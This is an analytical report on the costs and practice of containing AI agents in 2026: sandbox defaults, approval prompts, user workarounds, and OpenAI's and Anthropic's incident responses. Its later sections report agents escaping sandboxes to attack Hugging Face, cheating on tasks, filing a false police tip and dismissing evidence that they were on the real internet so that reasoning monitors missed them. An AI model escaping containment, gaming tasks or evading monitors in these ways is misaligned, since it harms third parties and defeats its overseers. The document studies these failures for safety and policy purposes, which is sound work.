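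A stored web page is a good substitute for the live one when an agent needs to find a fact or learn how a typical website is laid out, but a worse one when the live site would respond to the agent's actions. A shop's checkout page may reject an address, run out of stock or ask the customer to log in again, and a stored copy does none of this unless somebody has programmed it to. OpenAI also uses simulated websites, according to *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, the Ukrainian agency UNN's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Simulated websites can reproduce these responses, but engineers have to build them and update them as the real web changes.

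This matters commercially because OpenAI sells agents that browse websites and use apps for customers, and these agents eventually have to work on the live web even if they learned everything offline. An agent trained on simulations might do badly on a site that behaves in ways nobody simulated. It might also behave less safely there, since its developer will have had little chance to see how it acts when its actions have real effects. OpenAI seems to allow for this by saying "most evaluation", which doesn't rule out some tests that need the live web.

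Stored pages also stay the same from one run to the next, so a researcher can compare two models without wondering whether a website changed in between. For training and many tests, that could make up for some of the lost realism.

Nobody outside OpenAI has much basis for judging how well the offline world works. Infocom and UNN both describe its effectiveness compared with open access as uncertain. A developer could settle the question by training two otherwise identical models, one with live access and one without, and comparing them on unfamiliar live websites. This would be expensive for a frontier model, and training the model with live access would involve the risk that OpenAI is trying to avoid. OpenAI has an interest in saying that it can train safely without losing much, since it wants to continue training and to sell the results. Its use of the method is somewhat better evidence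 than its statements, because a company with strong competitors would be unlikely to adopt a method that it expected to ruin its products.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, was more doubtful about cutting off data centres. He told Fortune that research teams would in effect have to move into the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere, because they could no longer work remotely. According to UNN's account of his remarks, he also called this a huge overhead and was unsure whether the security benefits would justify the burden on a company that did it alone.

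Adler and OpenAI disagree less than they seem to. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* explains that Adler was talking about an "air gap", a physical separation between a data centre and the internet. A developer can instead block agents' internet traffic and still let authorized employees connect from their offices. But the data centre still has an outside connection, so the separation depends on software and settings that can be wrong. An air gap gives more protection but is far more burdensome. OpenAI's claim that models don't need the live internet doesn't address Adler's point about the people who train them.

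*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the research institute RAND, gives some idea of what the most demanding form of containment would involve. RAND designed these facilities to protect finished models from theft by hostile governments while the models are in use, not to contain them. But containment would use some of the same measures, including strict internal partitions and devices that let data flow in only one direction. RAND says developers could build such facilities now with proven technology. It recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response, because limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most other purposes. Fixed software would be a particular problem in a laboratory where thousands of researchers constantly make changes.

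Adler's remark about acting alone covers both the safety tax and the loss to rivals. OpenAI may not be the only developer taking the less demanding step of keeping its models off the live internet. Infocom reports that Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

### Why the cost may rise with capability

A more capable agent is better at finding weaknesses, so a boundary that contains one model may not contain the next. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox. A newer model, which could work on a goal for much longer, often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. A developer that tested its sandbox only with the earlier models would have learned little about whether it could contain the newer one.

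Developers therefore have to repeat their tests, and the testers have to keep up with the models. OpenAI had teams of agents, powered by its models with the strongest hacking ability, look for weaknesses in its research environments. According to the company's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use undetected by its monitoring systems. They did find previously unknown flaws and ways out of virtual machines, which OpenAI used to strengthen its defences. The company has reserved "substantial compute" for continuous testing of this kind. The results form part of its safety cases, documented arguments that an activity is safe enough, which it uses to decide whether training and evaluation can go ahead.

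"Substantial" could mean a thousandth of OpenAI's computing power or a tenth, and the difference matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to do the same. Either way, the commitment is a new kind of burden. A sandbox adds a little overhead to each task, but this testing uses computing power that could have trained or run models. It also has to continue as long as the models keep improving or the researchers keep changing their environments. If testing reveals a serious flaw, training may have to wait for the repair. OpenAI's September pause lasted at most eleven days, from the failure on 20 September until training resumed on 1 October.

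Ordinary isolation software may no longer be enough for the most capable agents. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with hacking skills, because it gives the agent too much to attack. Even a harmless feature such as a display gives the agent more to attack. Removing features makes a virtual machine safer, but an agent that learns to use ordinary programs may need the display. Security specialists outside the AI industry are now debating whether sandboxing can be sufficient at all, and the cryptographer Green tries to assess their arguments in the essay *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026).

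As agents improve, a company can also lose more capability to the same restrictions. When agents could do little more than complete a line of code, a company lost almost nothing by keeping them away from the payroll database. Once an agent can investigate failed payments as well as an employee can, the same restriction deprives the company of an employee's work. Anthropic similarly argues that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a whole team, the loss from not using them at all becomes large enough to favour adoption, provided that developers can make the products safe. Anthropic sells these agents, so it benefits if customers accept this argument, but supporters of strict containment could make the same observation as a warning.

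Containment could also come to require less effort. OpenAI expects AI models to soon do most security work, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that tools built around its hacking models had made the company far more secure than its staff could have made it unaided. If models can find and repair flaws faster than other models can exploit them, engineers might spend fewer hours on each boundary, even as the computing bill rises.

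Developers can also share some of the work. OpenAI contributed fixes to open-source software for flaws it had found, so other companies that use the software benefit without having to search for those flaws themselves. This reduces the work of containment for everyone, but it also gives each company a reason to leave the work to others.

### Which figures are measurements

The best-supported figures are for speed, which containment reduces only slightly. Containment may be a much greater burden in training and repeated testing, but the claims about those come mainly from OpenAI and people who have worked there.

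| Cost | Reported size | Basis | Who reports it, and their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation for agents | Tasks take 7% longer, or 11% with protected records | Measured on 12 tasks, against an ordinary sandbox | Abdollahi and colleagues, who designed the system |
| gVisor | 2–5 milliseconds per connection; 20–40% overhead when reading files | Approximate figures from one company | Maiti, who designed the system |
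| Processors and memory | 16.4–74.2% of an agent's running cost | Measured, but an uncontained agent needs a machine too | Li and colleagues, who propose a way to reduce it |
| Lost functions in coding sandboxes | 4 to 11 of 23 tests failed | Measured on five products | *SideKernel*, which tests its authors' own product |
| Securing research environments | "Great cost and delays" | Asserted | OpenAI, after a public failure |
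| Training on stored pages | Live internet unnecessary | Asserted | OpenAI, as Engadget reports; it wants to continue training |
| Air-gapping data centres | Researchers would have to work on site | A former insider's judgement | Adler, as UNN reports; he no longer works at OpenAI |
| Repeated testing of boundaries | "Substantial compute" | Asserted | OpenAI, as ETV Bharat reports; it wants to show that its training is safe |

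## What makers and users of AI agents choose

Companies that sell agents soon find out whether their customers think containment is worth the lost tasks and extra effort. A customer who finds a sandbox annoying can turn it off or buy a different agent. A few makers have published figures on how people use their sandboxes, and many more publish their default settings, which suggest what they expect customers to tolerate.

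### Fewer interruptions

In May 2026 Anthropic released usage figures for Claude Code, including the 93% approval rate mentioned earlier. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users. The sandbox, which lets commands write in the project folder but blocks the network by default, cut approval prompts by 84%.

The 84% figure is older than the rest and seems to come from Anthropic's own staff rather than its customers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox, gave the same number for the company's internal usage. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* repeats it as the company's claim, without independent evidence.

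The effect was smaller for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. An agent that normally stopped 50 times a day would stop 8 times with Anthropic's sandbox and 30 times with Cursor's. The two companies may be counting different things. Cursor may also have had fewer interruptions to remove, because it already let users list commands that could run without approval.

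Both figures measure convenience and are very weak evidence about safety. Suppose that Anthropic's percentages all applied to one group of users, who used to see 1,000 prompts and refused 70 of them. With the sandbox they would see 160 prompts, but the percentages don't show how many of the 70 would be among them. If all 70 concerned actions outside the sandbox's limits, users would still see every one and would refuse 44% of prompts, which might make them pay more attention. If the refusals were spread evenly, users would see only about 11 of the 70, and the agent would carry out the other 59 actions without asking. These would take place inside the sandbox, so many might be harmless, though some could still ruin the user's code.

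People refuse slow or pointless commands as well as dangerous ones, so a refusal doesn't always prevent an accident. Inattentive users also probably approved some dangerous commands. To measure avoided harm, a company would have to compare accidents among similar users with and without the sandbox. It would also have to adjust for how careful users are, since people who choose a sandbox may already be more careful.

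The figure for experienced users also combines people who approve everything inside a sandbox with people who approve everything without one, which makes it hard to interpret. The first group has replaced supervision with containment, while the second has given up most of its supervision and gained only speed.

The figures do help explain how companies sell containment. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide for Codex users, lists less approval fatigue as the first reason to use a sandbox. Docker, best known for its container software, advertises a sandbox for other companies' agents by promising that users can give an instruction, step away and come back to finished, tested code. By default, Docker runs Cursor's agent in that sandbox with no approval prompts. As in the earlier payroll agent example, the boundary replaces approvals, so the risk falls only if the boundary prevents more harm than the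 approvals did. When users approve 93% of the prompts they see, the boundary can probably do that outside the project folder, but it doesn't protect the code inside.

### How Anthropic isolates three products

Anthropic sells agents to people with very different skills and isolates each product differently. The claude.ai chat service runs code in a container with gVisor. Anthropic says this design mainly protects its own infrastructure, and its customers from one another, since the agent has no access to the user's computer.

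Claude Code runs on the user's computer. Before Anthropic added a sandbox, it relied on users to approve the agent's actions. Anthropic considered this reasonable because most users were programmers. Programmers can read a command and see what it would delete, and they already install software from strangers several times a week.

Claude Cowork also runs on the user's computer, but asking office workers to approve commands would make them responsible for a decision they aren't equipped to make. Anthropic concluded that these users need a boundary that is always on, so it put Cowork in a virtual machine.

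| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's code runs | Anthropic's servers | The user's computer | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Isolation | Container, deleted after the session | Optional sandbox around commands | Virtual machine, always on |
| User's files it can change | None | The project folder, when sandboxed | The folder the user picks |
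| Must the user understand commands? | No | Yes | No |
| Delay from isolation | Starting a container | Very little | Starting a full virtual machine |

Haugland explains that Cursor's engineers decided against virtual machines on Macs because they considered the start-up delay and memory use unacceptable. They also rejected containers, which would have restricted the agent to Linux programs. They chose a sandboxing tool built into the Mac's operating system, as Anthropic did for Claude Code. Anthropic accepted the slower start of a virtual machine for people who couldn't supervise the agent themselves, but both coding products use the lighter isolation.

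Anthropic's principle is to match isolation to the user's ability to supervise. This is a sensible way to decide who can handle approvals, but it gives the least isolation to programmers, whose computers often hold keys to company servers and databases. Programmers are better than office workers at judging commands, but their mistakes will do them at least as much harm. The person who pasted the harmful instruction into Claude Code in the February 2026 exercise worked at an AI company. Anthropic expects expertise to help less over time, because agents are writing longer and more ambitious commands and users are starting to run several agents at once.

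Cowork also relies on its users' judgement more than the table suggests. They choose the folder, and they can connect the agent to other services. The agent's code is well isolated in a virtual machine, but Cowork's "computer use" feature lets Claude control the mouse and open programs on the user's actual desktop. Pluto Security, a security company, quotes Anthropic's warning that this feature runs outside the virtual machine. It could hardly work inside, because the programs that people want Claude to operate are on the desktop.

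### Reliability and monitoring

Two practical problems with Cowork made isolation less attractive, and neither had much to do with competitors. When Cowork ran entirely inside its virtual machine and failed to start, the agent couldn't tell the user what was wrong. Anthropic moved the part that talks to the user outside the virtual machine, where Claude can now help fix the fault.

Anthropic believes this change barely affected security, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network the agent's code can reach. This seems right for the code. But in the original design, no program outside the virtual machine had the authority to make an exception, and the company had presented this as an advantage over Claude Code. Anthropic now treats the connected tools it moved out like any other software a user might install, and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow. The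 change suggests that developers will give up some isolation for reliability when they think the loss is small. It isn't evidence that competition loosens containment, because even a monopolist would have had to fix a product that sometimes failed to start.

The other problem is that customers' security software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic offers event logs that administrators can collect afterwards, but acknowledges that these are not the same as live monitoring. It advises other developers to plan early for discussing this limitation with customers.

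OpenAI also offers logs for Codex. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that these logs can record the user's prompts, each approval decision, tool results, and any connection that the network rules allowed or blocked. OpenAI's security team uses them to work out why an agent did something that looked suspicious, which ordinary monitoring software can't explain. Detailed agent logs could therefore make up for some of the visibility that isolation removes, though according to OpenAI's documentation, log export is off until a customer enables it.

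Customers can have a good reason to object to isolation. A bank that has to monitor every computer it owns might reject an agent in a sealed virtual machine it can't monitor and buy a less isolated one that it can. Monitoring and containment usually support each other, but here the customer may have to choose between them.

### Present defaults

The table shows the defaults of four coding agents that run on the user's computer. It draws on OpenAI's documentation as of June 2026, Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* as of August, and Cursor's *Run Modes* and Anthropic's guide as of October.

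| Agent | Sandbox at first start | Network inside the sandbox | How the user changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex | On | Blocked | Picks "Full access" from a menu, or adds an option at start-up |
| Cursor | On for commands that can run in it | Open to listed sites | Picks "Run Everything" in the settings |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Off | Blocked until someone approves an address | Types a command to turn it on |
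| Google's Gemini CLI | Off | Open, in the standard Mac profile | Adds an option at start-up, or edits the settings |

All four do similar work for similar customers, so technical necessity can't explain the differences. OpenAI recommends that Codex start with read-only access in a folder that has no version history, presumably because the user couldn't undo a mistake. It labels the option with neither sandbox nor approvals "not recommended" and puts "dangerously" in the option's name. But OpenAI also says that users of the Codex app can select full access from a menu.

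The sandbox in Anthropic's Claude Code may be off even for some people who think they have turned it on. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to stop instead, according to Anthropic's guide. The sandbox doesn't work on Windows without a Linux compatibility layer. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to run the command again outside it. An organization that knows about these gaps can close each of them for its employees.

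Cursor loosened its default network restrictions within a year. When Cursor introduced the sandbox in version 2.0, its *Agent Sandboxing* told users that sandboxed commands could not access the network without approval. The default now allows access to any address on a list that Cursor supplies, which includes dozens of sites where programmers get tools and libraries. GitHub and large storage services are on the list, and people use them for much more than downloading libraries. Anthropic has learned to treat each permitted address as permission to use everything available there, and by that standard Cursor's default permits a lot.

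The competition argument predicts this kind of loosening, but Cursor might have done the same without competitors, because an agent that can't install a library annoys its users whether or not they have an alternative. In another respect, Cursor made containment more common. On 29 May 2026 it introduced a recommended default, Auto-review, which runs commands in the sandbox when they work there and sends the others to a second model for a decision. A week earlier it had stopped offering new users the setting that asks for approval of every action, although they can recreate it by leaving their list of approved actions empty.

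Other makers are divided as well. Zed, a code editor, now sandboxes its agent's commands by default and forbids network requests. Devin's command-line agent and Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* let users decide whether to use a sandbox. Google added a sandbox to Antigravity, another of its coding products, but left it off at first, according to the blogger DeepakNess in *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here*.

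These makers all offer a sandbox without a law requiring it, which supports the view that some containment is voluntary. But what they offer falls short of what specialists recommend. Besides the two mandatory limits mentioned earlier, on network access and on writing outside the workspace, NVIDIA's red team wants agents blocked from changing configuration files anywhere. Codex, Cursor and Zed restrict both network access and writing by default for commands that run inside their sandboxes. Claude Code and Gemini CLI restrict neither until the user turns on a setting, and Gemini CLI's standard Mac profile leaves the network open even then.

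Makers disagree much less about isolating agents that run on the makers' own machines. The cloud versions of Codex, Claude Code and Cursor all run in isolated environments. One likely reason is that an accident could damage the maker's systems or expose one customer's data to another. Customers also lose less from isolation, because a cloud machine never had access to their other files.

### Why users turn the sandbox off

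Haugland reports that by February 2026, a third of requests on the platforms that Cursor's sandbox supported were running inside it. This is the most direct figure on sandbox use in practice, but it is hard to interpret. The other two thirds must include requests from people who rejected the sandbox, people who never noticed it, and people using models that didn't support it yet. Because the figure counts requests, a few heavy users could have a large effect on it. The share has probably risen since Auto-review became the recommended default in May, but any rise would reflect the new default more than a change in what users want.

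Some users avoid sandboxes because too many things fail inside them. In *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user said that approving every action was too annoying, running everything was unsafe, and failures in the sandbox wasted time. They preferred to keep a list of trusted commands and run those without isolation. *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, a post on Google's forum, describes how Antigravity's sandbox blocked ordinary project tools. That user kept the sandbox on and worked around the problem by temporarily disabling one of the project's settings files between saves.

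The two complaints show how the lost tasks measured in the previous section lead to decisions. When a command fails, users look for the setting that makes it work, rather than weighing the expected harm of an escape against the drawbacks of a sandbox. Two complaints aren't evidence of how common these problems are, since people mostly visit such forums when something has gone wrong.

Better engineering can prevent some of this. Haugland reports that when Cursor compared agents with and without the sandbox on its internal benchmark, contained agents often repeated a failing command without asking for the extra permission they needed. The engineers then changed the program so that it showed the agent which restriction had caused the failure. The agents recovered much better and their scores improved significantly, although the sandbox was no looser. A developer that stopped after the first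 test would have overestimated how much containment has to reduce capability.

Users who want stronger isolation have had to do more work. The programmer's blog post *Agentics*, from 12 Grams of Carbon, argues that people want agents to be autonomous, easy to set up and secure, but that an agent can be only two of these. An agent installed on a laptop is easy and autonomous, one that asks for constant approval is easy and secure, and one in a purpose-built isolated service is autonomous and secure but takes about a month to set up. Docker's product and the agent makers' cloud versions should shorten that setup time considerably. If the post is right about why people settle for less isolation, more of them should choose stronger isolation as these products improve.

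### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an agent program that people install on their own computers, is the main counterexample to the idea that users demand containment. It is used widely enough that Docker names it in advertising and Abdollahi and colleagues chose it for their speed tests. According to OpenClaw's documentation, its sandbox is off by default. Even when a user turns it on, only the agent's tools run inside it, while the program that coordinates them still runs directly on the computer. Users can also exempt particular tools. The developers admit that the sandbox is not a perfect boundary, but believe it does limit the damage from a foolish mistake.

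By default, OpenClaw runs without a sandbox. People evidently find it useful enough to install, and if they worried a great deal about its access, a competitor with tighter defaults should have been able to win them over. But users who never read the documentation might not know they had a choice, so OpenClaw's spread shows that many people tolerate weak containment, not that they prefer it.

Some OpenClaw users have isolated it by means other than its own sandbox. Docker claims that Docker's sandbox makes it practical to run OpenClaw without dedicated hardware such as a Mac mini, which implies that people had been buying separate computers for it. That is an expensive form of containment, and a count of people who had enabled OpenClaw's own sandbox would miss it. A good survey of deployed agents would need to ask about separate machines, containers and network rules as well as the product's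 sandbox setting.

### When buyers favour containment

The evidence suggests that buyers like a sandbox when it replaces approvals they would otherwise have to give, and dislike it when it stops a command they wanted to run. This is why companies advertise fewer interruptions, and why the same product can please one user and annoy another. Containment therefore has a new competitor in a second model that approves actions automatically, which removes most of the interruptions without blocking any tool outright. Anthropic's version blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, although it also lets some harmful ones through. If users decide that is good enough, the sandbox will lose its main selling point. Cursor avoids the problem by using both, with the model reviewing only what the sandbox can't handle.

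Buyers also care who would suffer from an accident. OpenAI lets its customers choose full access from a menu but doesn't let its own employees choose it, although they can run some common commands outside the sandbox without approval. Devin and Claude Code both let a company's administrators require employees to use the sandbox. In these companies, the decision belongs to an administrator rather than to the employee whose command fails. The administrator would have to answer for a leak, and so has a good reason to accept some inconvenience on the employee's behalf. Business customers are therefore likely to reward containment more than individuals do.

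But customers can reward good containment only if they can recognize it. The programmer Simon Willison, in a note on Anthropic's account of its products, complained that makers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how much to trust them. Askell and colleagues had the same worry about safety in general. A developer can advertise a sandbox whether it is strong or weak, so customers may pay for one that gives them little protection.

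Outsiders have the least influence on these choices. Limits on writing files mostly protect the agent's owner. Limits on network access protect the owner's secrets and also stop the agent from damaging other people's systems. Makers have been more willing to relax the network limits. Gemini CLI's standard Mac profile restricts writing but leaves the network open, and Cursor kept its limits on writing while opening the network to a long list of sites. Giving OpenClaw its own Mac mini protects the user's files but doesn't protect anyone the agent might contact.

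This pattern could also arise because agents need the network for ordinary work much more often than they need to write outside their folder. The two explanations are hard to separate because makers would relax the same limit in either case. Codex and Zed block the network by default despite the inconvenience, so a maker can sell an agent that way. But the block also keeps their customers' code and passwords from leaking, and a customer with nothing worth stealing would have little reason to keep it on just to protect other people.

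## What frontier developers did in 2026

Customers have little influence over how developers isolate their training runs and internal tests. After a series of escapes in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts of this part of their work. Because the companies were describing their own failures, the accounts are better evidence of what they did and when than of why.

### OpenAI's sandboxes before and during July

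OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company already ran some training and test tasks in sandboxes on cloud machines. The company turned off internet access for some tasks and intended most of its agents to work separately. An earlier OpenAI statement on cyber resilience listed access controls, egress controls and monitoring among its layers of protection.

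The tests that went wrong in July had fewer layers of containment. OpenAI ran its models without its product safeguards to measure how well they could hack. Its automated monitoring did not cover these tests either, so containment depended almost entirely on the sandbox. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but it still failed. Agents reached the internet and exchanged messages with each other, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they took credentials and a limited amount of private data.

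The agents were mostly trying to cheat on their tasks, but the attack did not improve their scores. The main test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack. Agents rarely gave up on a task that seemed impossible, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour during training, when agents worked around broken tools.

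OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack earlier. In late May, about six weeks before it, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, security staff opened an incident, made repairs and let the tests resume. The leaders handling that incident did not know the significance of what agents had been doing, and by 8 July agents were outside the boundary again. Hugging Face publicly reported the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed its role on 21 July.

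This sandbox should have been one of the easiest to keep isolated, since a leak spoils the test and the company would not have lost customers by running a hacking test without internet access. The company wanted containment and had already paid for some, but it lacked a reliable way to get a warning from one team to the people who could stop the tests.

### The August pause

OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and later quarantined the model that had led the attack. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training through practice tasks and rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold and had not started as of 26 August.

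The attack was only one of the reasons OpenAI gave for tightening its sandboxes in August. On 7 August, the company had decided that Astra, a model in development, might have reached "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. It would have had grounds to tighten the sandboxes even if no agent had attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI began requiring stronger sandboxes for code that models write, and redesigned its networks so that compromising one component should not be enough to reach the internet. Work on Astra and anything related to hacking had to meet the strictest standard. OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first, and many other jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them too.

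Much of the response was supervision rather than containment. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. If staff receive a serious alert and can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for the stronger sandboxes.

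OpenAI also claimed that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

### The September pause and the offline policy

By September, OpenAI had replaced live internet access in frontier training with its collection of stored web pages, according to the company statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. On 20 September a model in training got outside this boundary and, Business Standard reports, reached an external chatbot. This escape was far less harmful than July's, but OpenAI still paused all its frontier training until 1 October.

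During its pause in training, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under the guidelines, which The Indian Express summarizes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should use their own models to attack their sandboxes and every service that a model could contact, and should keep records that agents can't alter. The guidelines do not cover agents that employees or customers use. OpenAI published them on 28 September and resumed training three days later, so it both wrote the standard and judged whether its own training was safe enough to restart.

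OpenAI's tests of its own boundaries suggest that much work remained after August. Following the Hugging Face attack, the company had removed many of the connections between its research environments and the outside, but kept some to services for measuring performance, logging and checking identities. Business Standard reports that, in the tests described earlier, teams of agents gained limited internet access through weaknesses in almost every one of these services. The two-week pause in the summer was evidently too short to find those weaknesses.

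OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced the offline policy on 23 October. OpenAI was already keeping its training offline before the September failure, so the announcement came at least a month after the decision. Inferring the company's motives from the date of the announcement could easily lead to a mistake.

The policy was still in force on 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how safeguards change as a model moves from research to employees and then to customers. OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave, and allows more access later. It wrote that its safety requirements slow releases, and that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet them. It also concluded from the July attack that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.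 A Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Once someone orders a research job to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds.

### Anthropic's changes before the incidents

Anthropic tightened some of its containment before either company had disclosed an escape. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Its computing clusters began blocking all outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer.

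In 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments and removed those until they were fixed.

These decisions were expensive for a company with strong competitors, and no public accident had forced them. Anthropic explained that Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that its staff were using many more autonomous agents. Much of the April work therefore protected Anthropic itself from theft and damage, which even a purely self-interested developer would want.

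Anthropic acknowledges that the effort failed to cover evaluations, especially those run by other organizations. An accident in such a test is more likely to harm third parties than the developer, because the tests run on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems. Anthropic doesn't give this as the reason for the gap, but the incentives discussed earlier would make a gap there likely.

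### What Anthropic found after OpenAI's disclosure

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar failures (Fortune, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. It disclosed the incidents on 30 July. The two organizations it had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

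All three incidents happened in tests built by a contractor, Irregular. The tests should have had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left the connection open. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Closing the connection would have had almost no drawbacks, because the tests did not need the internet and both companies thought they had already turned it off. Neither a need for internet access nor pressure from rivals explains why the connection stayed open for months, although competition may have left people with less time to check. Noosphere89 predicted that developers would choose cheap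 sandboxes, and Anthropic did choose one, but nobody verified that it was working.

In July the company called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude had been told that everything was a simulation. But after more analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. In a simulated version of the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30%.

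This revision strengthens the case for outside limits. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. A closed network connection works regardless of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's new live monitors did catch these behaviours reliably, but again the company already knew what to look for.

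By 31 August, internal and external hacking tests were running again. Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards must now agree to a set of practices. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the task has a solution and let the model try to escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox. Anthropic had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some remained paused.

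OpenAI's models were also involved in incidents at outside testers. According to OpenAI, one happened at Irregular, again because a configuration mistake left internet access open. Another happened at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access to make its tests more realistic. Competing developers can therefore depend on the same tester's sandbox, so improving it helps all of them.

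### The two internet cut-offs

On 9 October Anthropic extended its ban on live internet access to all internal evaluations. The ban had previously covered only hacking tests and some other high-risk evaluations. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude models had submitted real forms, run commands on a university's server and obtained data that normally costs money. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The police received it on 18 July, but Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, a delay the department called "unacceptable".

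Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the ones it had disclosed before, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Even so, its broadest restriction came after them. The company dropped some public tests and moved others offline. This is a competitive disadvantage, because developers use public web-search tests to compare their models, and these tests normally run on the live internet.

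| | Anthropic, 9 October | OpenAI, 23 October |
|---|---|---|
| What has no live internet access | All internal evaluations | Frontier training and most evaluation |
| What replaces it | Offline versions of some tests | Stored web pages and practice tools |
| Agents that customers use | No change announced | Can still use live websites |
| Condition for ending | Anthropic confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour | Safeguards improve enough to "justify broader internet access" |

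The two policies have different gaps. Anthropic's announcement concerned evaluations. The Tribune's account mentions repairs to training environments, but not a general ban on internet access during training. OpenAI's policy allows some evaluations to use the live web. Neither policy restricts what customers' agents can reach, although those agents run with safeguards that many of the tests lacked.

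Engadget also lists Google among the developers with reported incidents, but doesn't describe how Google contained its models or what it changed. To properly test whether developers adopt containment voluntarily, we would need dated accounts from Google, Meta and Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, including any that had no publicly reported accident. OpenAI and Anthropic may have behaved differently from other developers, or they may only have published more.

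### Why the companies acted

Developers might tighten containment on their own once they see a risk, or they might do it only after public harm or to head off regulators. Events in 2026 provide some evidence for each explanation.

Anthropic's work in April is the best evidence that developers respond to risks they see, because it came more than three months before the Hugging Face attack. Its halt on 23 July is further evidence, since no victim had complained. OpenAI's September pause was a strong reaction to an escape that seems to have done little damage. But OpenAI had a warning in late May and did not contain its agents properly. Arguably, the company hadn't yet seen the risk, because the team that noticed the agent's behaviour was not the team that decided whether tests continued. If so, a developer acts when somebody with the authority to stop a run understands the danger, which may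 be long after somebody else has noticed it. OpenAI seems to agree, since it has written clearer rules on who must hear about a problem, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

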